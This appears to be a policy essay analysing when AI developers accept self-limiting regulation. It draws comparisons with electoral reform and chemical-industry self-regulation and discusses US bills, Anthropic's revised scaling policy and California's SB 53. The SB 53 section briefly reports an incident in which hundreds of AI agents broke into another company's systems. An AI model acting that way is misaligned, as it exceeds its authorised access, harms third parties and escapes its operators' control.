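| Reps. Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | The FRONTIER Act, under the Commerce Department |
| Sens. Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | An Energy Department programme to test advanced models for risks such as loss of control |
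| Reps. Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | A compulsory "kill switch" in powerful models, and power for the Department of Homeland Security to order shutdowns |
| Sens. John Thune (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | A bill that they had not published by mid-September |

Each proposal had sponsors from both parties, but none had enough support to pass. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee responsible, was not in the talks on the Thune–Klobuchar bill and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. This is one of Rahat and Hazan's barriers to reform, in which a majority wants change but can't agree on a replacement. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), but most members were about to leave for the election. NPR reported that Democrats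 seemed ready to wait until January, when they hoped to control at least one chamber.

### Rivals that the law can't reach

American AI developers compete with Chinese ones, while parties in New Zealand's parliament have no foreign rivals for their seats. Foreign competition makes the developers less likely than the parties to accept a limit on themselves, as in the restraint game when a third firm is outside the law. DuPont had a similar problem until the Montreal Protocol also covered European producers.

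A comparable treaty on AI looks distant. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media called the proposed slowdown an American strategy of containment, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. Yet the American government seems more opposed to rules than its main rival. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's position even with that of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Foreign competition is therefore a strong reason to expect resistance to pacing, but a weak reason to expect resistance to audits, which do little to reduce a developer's lead.

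### What regulators don't know

Anyone with the election results can calculate how many seats a party would win under another system, but an AI regulator can't calculate the risk of losing control of a model from public information. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. A regulator would need access to those models to judge whether the employees are right.

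This difference makes consent more likely but less valuable. A company that supplies most of the expertise can expect to influence the standards, so it has less to fear from a regulator. Philip Morris's lawyers drafted model legislation for the same reason. Opponents of stronger checks can appeal to secrecy, as the industry group NetChoice did when it objected that the June draft's audits might expose trade secrets. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen, by contrast, complained that without federal staff to enforce it, the law would be "just words on paper".

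A developer's reaction to a proposal for evaluators inside the company, or for well-paid government experts, is more informative than its reaction to regulation in general, because either proposal would reduce the advantage it gets from its private knowledge.

### Few firms and fast decisions

Berkowitz reported that the four largest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Mass parties can't move that fast. It took Prime Minister Lange one evening to promise New Zealanders a referendum, but his colleagues made him withdraw the promise. A chief executive has fewer people to persuade than a prime minister does, and a handful of companies can watch each other more easily than hundreds of legislators can.

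Because there are few frontier developers, they are more likely than politicians to reach an agreement. But each refusal also does more damage, since a single company of Meta's size can spoil a common limit that the others would accept. If the president listens to that company, it can come close to having a veto without holding public office.

### Slow laws

New Zealand's deciding referendum on electoral reform came seven years after the Royal Commission reported, and the Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the first warning about CFCs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasts the slowness of political institutions with the speed of AI progress. He notes that models could hardly write one sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code the biggest developers use.

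The speed of AI development makes a timely statute less likely and a voluntary agreement more attractive. It may also make developers more willing to accept a neutral rule, because a developer may not know whether it will lead in a year, whereas a party with a comfortable lead in the polls has a fair idea of its position at the next election. The cautious version of party A chose proportional representation as insurance against a bad result, and a cautious developer could accept a common limit for the same reason. Pilet and Bol's study of 84 parties suggests that this effect is weak, since uncertainty mostly made parties keep the rules they had.

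### Harm that the next election can't undo

France adopted proportional representation in 1985 and dropped it in 1986. A bad electoral system may give a country a bad parliament for a few years, but voters and legislators survive to correct it. Some of the harms that AI researchers fear, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus or a permanent loss of control over AI, would leave no such opportunity.

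Electoral reform has often followed a visible failure, and some legislators expect AI law to do the same. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment", Senator Mark Warner said in ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). The article notes that Congress and the White House responded quickly to the financial crisis of 2008 and to COVID-19, but both responses came after the emergency had begun. If the first serious AI accident is also the worst, waiting for an accident to prompt reform would be too late.

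A developer that takes this irreversible danger seriously should accept limits earlier than a political party would, because its owners and staff would suffer too. But opponents of a slowdown also fear an irreversible loss, a permanent Chinese lead. Whether irreversibility makes a particular developer more willing to accept limits therefore depends on which loss its leaders think more likely.

### What the case studies can't show

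These differences would matter less if the older evidence were strong, but much of it comes from a few successful reforms. Sakamoto admitted to studying only successes, and accounts of companies that reversed their positions have the same weakness, because historians write about DuPont's reversal more readily than about the companies that never reversed.

Researchers cannot tell whether scandals lead incumbents to accept limits on themselves by studying only those who accepted. Suppose that 80 of 100 incumbents recently faced a scandal, and that eight of those 80 accepted a limit, as did two of the other 20. Both groups accepted at a rate of 10%, so the scandals made no difference. But eight of the ten who accepted had faced a scandal, so researchers who studied only those ten could wrongly conclude that scandals cause reform.

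The number of cases is also very small. All three candidates for self-limiting reform in Renwick's count came in 1993 and 1994, after the Cold War had ended and when voters had lost confidence in their politicians, so they are not fully independent tests. Larger studies, such as the one of 319 European elections, avoid this problem but mostly cover modest changes that the parties behind them expected to benefit from. Aidt and Franck studied 244 constituencies, enough for good statistics, but only one British reform.

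Several causes usually operate at once, and researchers then have to infer motives from what happened. DuPont's support for limits on CFCs is an example:

- **Expected gain:** DuPont wanted a treaty because its expensive substitutes would sell only if governments restricted CFCs.
- **Outside pressure:** DuPont wanted a treaty because one of its own scientists thought strict American regulation was inevitable, and an international agreement would be easier to live with.

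Both explanations fit the company's conduct in 1986. Choosing between them would require a period when only one cause was present, and the record contains no clear example. In the late 1970s, the government was already restricting aerosols, but the company's possible substitutes were not good enough to sell.

Internal documents like those of Philip Morris can settle such questions, but for AI companies researchers have only essays, leaked drafts and the timing of announcements, which executives can choose with an audience in mind.

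Comparing AI developers with elections and older industries is more useful for deciding what to watch than for estimating how likely a law is to pass. Each explanation of why people who benefit from rules agree to change them needs a prediction that could turn out wrong, because an explanation that fits every outcome is no help.

### Predictions for 2027

The first results will come in January, when the six signatories of the White House Accord are due to set standards for their controls and hold board reviews (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). These steps are voluntary, so they will show little about binding oversight. Better tests will come when the new Congress takes up a bill that could pass.

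| Explanation | What developers should do in 2027 if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Seat maximisation (expected gain) | Change position with their prospects. A developer that pulls ahead becomes cooler towards a power to stop models, while one that falls behind or fears another export order wants a statute. | A developer that expects to stay ahead keeps backing a power to stop its own models and leaves the drafting to others. |
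| Raising rivals' costs | Support audits and reports with a high fixed cost, and resist exemptions for smaller competitors. | The largest developers lobby for duties that apply only to them, such as a wait for whoever has the strongest model. |
| Outside pressure | Offer more as a strict bill nears passage, and less if a presidential veto looks certain. | A developer keeps asking for the same strong terms after the threat of a stricter law has gone. |
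| Shocks | Move little without a new accident, then quickly accept a bill that already exists after a serious one. | Developers accept binding oversight in a quiet year, or a serious accident leaves their positions unchanged. |
| Decisions handed to citizens or commissions | Keep the public exercises they sponsor advisory, and face stricter proposals from any body they don't control. | An independent body recommends no more than developers already do, or a developer agrees in advance to obey an assembly's verdict. |
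| Shared restraint | Back penalties on themselves if the law covers every serious rival, and oppose a law that leaves one out. | A developer that called for common limits lobbies against an enforceable version that covers all its main rivals. |

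## Whether reforms last after the pressure fades

Most of the tests for 2027 concern what developers will accept while Congress is paying attention. A concession is worth much less if the incumbent can withdraw it once that attention moves elsewhere. Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the right to vote depends on the assumption that nobody can take the vote back after the elite has shared it, but few other reforms have had that protection.

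### Keeping or losing a new electoral system

In November 2011, 18 years after New Zealanders voted to adopt mixed-member proportional representation, a government led by the National Party held a referendum on whether to keep it. The referendum gave opponents a second chance to defeat the reform, but support rose from about 54% in 1993 to 57.8%. The official count was 1,267,955 votes to keep the system and 926,819 to change it, according to the New Zealand Gazette's *Declaration of Result of the Referendum on New Zealand's Voting System*.

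Even a defeat in 2011 would not have removed the system at once. According to the Otago Daily Times' *MPP looks set to stay*, if more than half of voters had wanted change, Parliament would have decided whether to hold another referendum in 2014 between the existing system and the most popular alternative. Supporters of plurality rule therefore needed to win two votes to bring it back, just as reformers had needed to win two to get rid of it in 1992 and 1993. The procedural barriers that Rahat and Hazan describe protect whichever system is in force, including a new one.

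The 75% threshold in Parliament now protected the new system too, and small parties had seats to defend. A large party that needed their support to govern had good reason not to suggest going back to the old system.

Italy's 1993 reform and France's 1985 reform had no such protection, and later parliamentary majorities replaced both, even though about 83% of Italian voters had backed the Italian reform. The size of the original vote seems to have mattered less than how hard the rule was to change afterwards.

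### California's commission after Texas redrew its map

California voters gave an independent commission power over congressional districts, then suspended that power by approving Proposition 50. In August 2025 the Texas Legislature redrew the state's congressional map, without waiting for a census or a court order, to try to win Republicans five more seats. California's Democratic legislature drew a map meant to shift five seats to the Democrats and put it to voters as Proposition 50. According to the California Secretary of State's *Analysis by the Legislative Analyst*, the new map did not have to follow the commission's rules, which forbid the commission to consider political parties or incumbents.

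Voters approved Proposition 50 on 4 November 2025 by 64.4% to 35.6%, the California Secretary of State's *Statement of Vote* shows. That was a larger share than the 61% who gave the commission its congressional role in 2010. The legislature's map applies through 2030, and the commission is due to draw a new one in 2031, according to the Secretary of State's *Official Title and Summary*. The commission's state legislative maps stayed in place, as the Hoover Institution's *Who draws legislative district lines, and how often do they change?* notes.

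California's plan worked. Five of the state's Republicans lost their congressional seats in November 2026, leaving the party with four of 52 seats in a state where a quarter of voters are Republicans (Walters, 2026, *California's congressional gerrymander worked. What happens after the next census?*). Texas's plan failed, as Democrats won four of the five districts that Republicans had targeted, another case of a party misjudging its own reform.

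Proposition 50 also declared support for independent commissions in every state, so it didn't reject commissions in general. California had limited itself while Texas had not, much like a developer that slows down while its rival races. California's Democrats stopped limiting themselves and asked Congress for a rule that would bind both sides.

The expiry date may not hold, because by 2031 the newly elected members will have served for several years and will have reason to want a similar map. In an earlier column, Walters (2026) suggested that Democratic leaders might persuade voters to abolish the commission, which would return map-drawing to a legislature that the party controls. People who gain from undoing a reform can defend their gains, just as New Zealand's small parties defended theirs.

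Courts have forced fairer maps on unwilling legislatures, but that protection depends on who the judges are. North Carolina's supreme court imposed fairer maps for the 2022 elections. Judicial elections then made the court more conservative, and it reversed its rulings at the request of Republican legislators. The legislature passed gerrymandered maps again in late 2023. The Brennan Center's *Redistricting Litigation Roundup* treats this as the one notable retreat among 13 states where courts had ordered new maps since the 2020 census.

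| Reform | Who could undo it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's mixed-member system, 1993 | 75% of Parliament, or a majority of voters | Voters kept it in 2011 |
| Italy's mixed system, 1993 | A majority in parliament | Replaced in 2005 |
| France's proportional system, 1985 | A majority in parliament | Repealed in 1986 |
| California's congressional commission, 2010 | A majority of voters, on the legislature's proposal | Suspended in 2025, through 2030 |
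| North Carolina's court-ordered maps, 2022 | A majority of the court | Reversed in 2023 |

A high bar to repeal fits these cases better than popular approval does. But California's commission was as well protected against its own legislature as New Zealand's system was, and voters still set it aside because most of them decided that the other side was no longer following the same rules.

### Responsible Care

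A company that regulates itself can stop whenever it likes, or carry on in name only. The best evidence on what happens in practice comes from Responsible Care, a programme that the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's main trade body, created in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s.

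Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies to reduce waste but did not say by how much. Each company set its own targets and reported its own progress, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

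In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the business scholars King and Lenox examined 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They took the emissions that plants must report to the federal government and weighted them by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated each plant's expected emissions from its size and line of business, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate. A firm's score was the average of these differences across its plants.

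The firms that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same business, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and progress sped up after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before the programme began. King and Lenox suggest that membership could act as a "smoke screen", making it harder for outsiders to tell careful firms from careless ones.

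The evidence that the programme failed to help is stronger than the evidence that members did worse than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That is a weak test, because it could detect an effect only in the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

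King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear operators' institute, whose members knew that the federal regulator could close their plants. They conclude that self-regulation probably needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". Responsible Care later moved in that direction. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quoted the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited the research with a direct role in improving the programme.

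The research was possible because federal law has required plants to disclose their emissions since 1987. Nobody has comparable figures for AI developers, so a safety programme could achieve nothing for much longer before anyone noticed.

### How voluntary measures affect demand for a law

A weak voluntary programme can still help an industry by making a law seem less urgent. Suppose a strict law would cost the industry 20 and has a 50% chance of passing, for an expected cost of 10. If the programme costs 3 and cuts that chance to 25%, the expected total falls to 8. The industry saves more if it can quietly drop the programme after legislators have moved on.

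*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested the first part of this reasoning in experiments with voters, activists and government officials. All three groups were less inclined to seek strict environmental regulation when companies had adopted fairly modest voluntary programmes. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

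The White House Accord of September 2026 might have this effect on AI policy, though Microsoft's absence could weaken it. Congress does not seem to have relaxed. Seven weeks after the signing, Trahan published a version of the FRONTIER Act that would leave in place the stronger state laws her July text would have overridden. The experiments measured what people wanted, and a modest drop in support matters most when a bill is close to passing.

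### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were and set the safeguards each level required. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

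Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise to stop, though Anthropic kept its duty to explain itself. The company told reporters that the reasons were "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it was keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent and accountable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and regular risk reports with provision for external review.

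Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw this as a broken promise, and that some now considered any developer's safety commitments worthless. He asked why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic could not keep one.

Anthropic's explanation is consistent with its later conduct. If a developer that slows down alone falls behind, it makes sense to drop a promise to slow down and ask for a law that binds everyone. Amodei asked for such a law seven months later. The company also delayed its next model in 2026, though it had no written duty to. But competition was already a danger in 2023, and the promise was useful only if it would hold under competition. A promise to pause is easy to keep while models are too weak to trigger it, so the temptation to drop it grows as models get closer to that point.

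Anthropic has kept revising the policy, and lists versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 as taking effect between 2 April and 26 May 2026. Frequent updates may be sensible when the technology changes fast, but outsiders who want to hold a company to its commitments have to check which version applies.

xAI, which missed its own deadline for a safety policy in 2025, gives little reason to rely on other developers' voluntary promises either. OpenAI's agreement to let a nonprofit committee halt a release is probably stronger, because the company made it to state attorneys general.

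### SB 53 in its first year

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025 as a way to stop developers from cutting back on safety. Five months later, with the law already in force, it weakened its own safety promise. SB 53 could not have prevented this. It penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*), but a developer can rewrite its framework, publish the new version and comply with that.

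Only California's attorney general can sue under the law, and a court can impose at most $1 million per violation. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, that is about 26 minutes of revenue. In the earlier example, a 75-day delay cost a leading developer $410 million, so skipping a delay that its framework required would be profitable unless the state proved more than 400 violations and won the maximum for each. Damage to its reputation would probably deter the developer more than the fine.

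Legislators weakened the law before passing it. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, exempted misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Developers no longer have to publish their assessments of models they use only internally, and instead send the state a confidential summary.

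No penalty or lawsuit under SB 53 seems to have become public by early December 2026. Developers may have obeyed the law, broken it without being caught, or settled problems privately with the attorney general. No public evidence yet shows which of these happened. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the state's first yearly report on safety incidents will come only after 1 January 2027, and it will combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names.

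The attack on Hugging Face shows the difficulty. ZwillGen, another law firm, describes a critical safety incident as model behaviour that causes or materially risks death, serious injury or loss of control over the system. Hundreds of agents breaking into another company's systems sounds like a loss of control, but the narrower definitions may exclude it because nobody was hurt. If the law applied, and OpenAI discovered the incident when its security alert came on 19 July, it had until 3 August to report. A combined report without names is unlikely to show whether it met that deadline.

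The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Trust but Verify* (2026), published in November, treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. It describes basic choices California still has to make well, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. Few people know enough to advise on these choices, and they move between the companies and the state. One co-author has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives the incident reports.

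Slow enforcement in its first year does not mean California's law has failed. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, so developers would gain less from a repeal in California alone. The California Department of Technology must also recommend updates every year. Congress is the greater threat because it could override all three laws with one vote in each house and the president's signature.

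### Who would defend a federal law?

A federal statute would be harder to undo than a company's policy, because repealing it would normally need the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. The same requirement now makes the FRONTIER Act hard to pass. But even if the Act passed and was never repealed, it could go unused. A Commerce Secretary who disliked its emergency power could decline to issue any orders, just as North Carolina's new judges ended the protection of fair maps without changing the state constitution.

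The private bodies that audited the largest developers' frameworks would earn money from the Act, so they would have a reason to oppose its repeal, as New Zealand's small parties did. But if developers paid them, they might defend the audit requirement while making audits easier to pass. The power to suspend a model would have fewer defenders, because nobody would earn money from suspensions and people whom a suspension saved from an accident would probably never know it.
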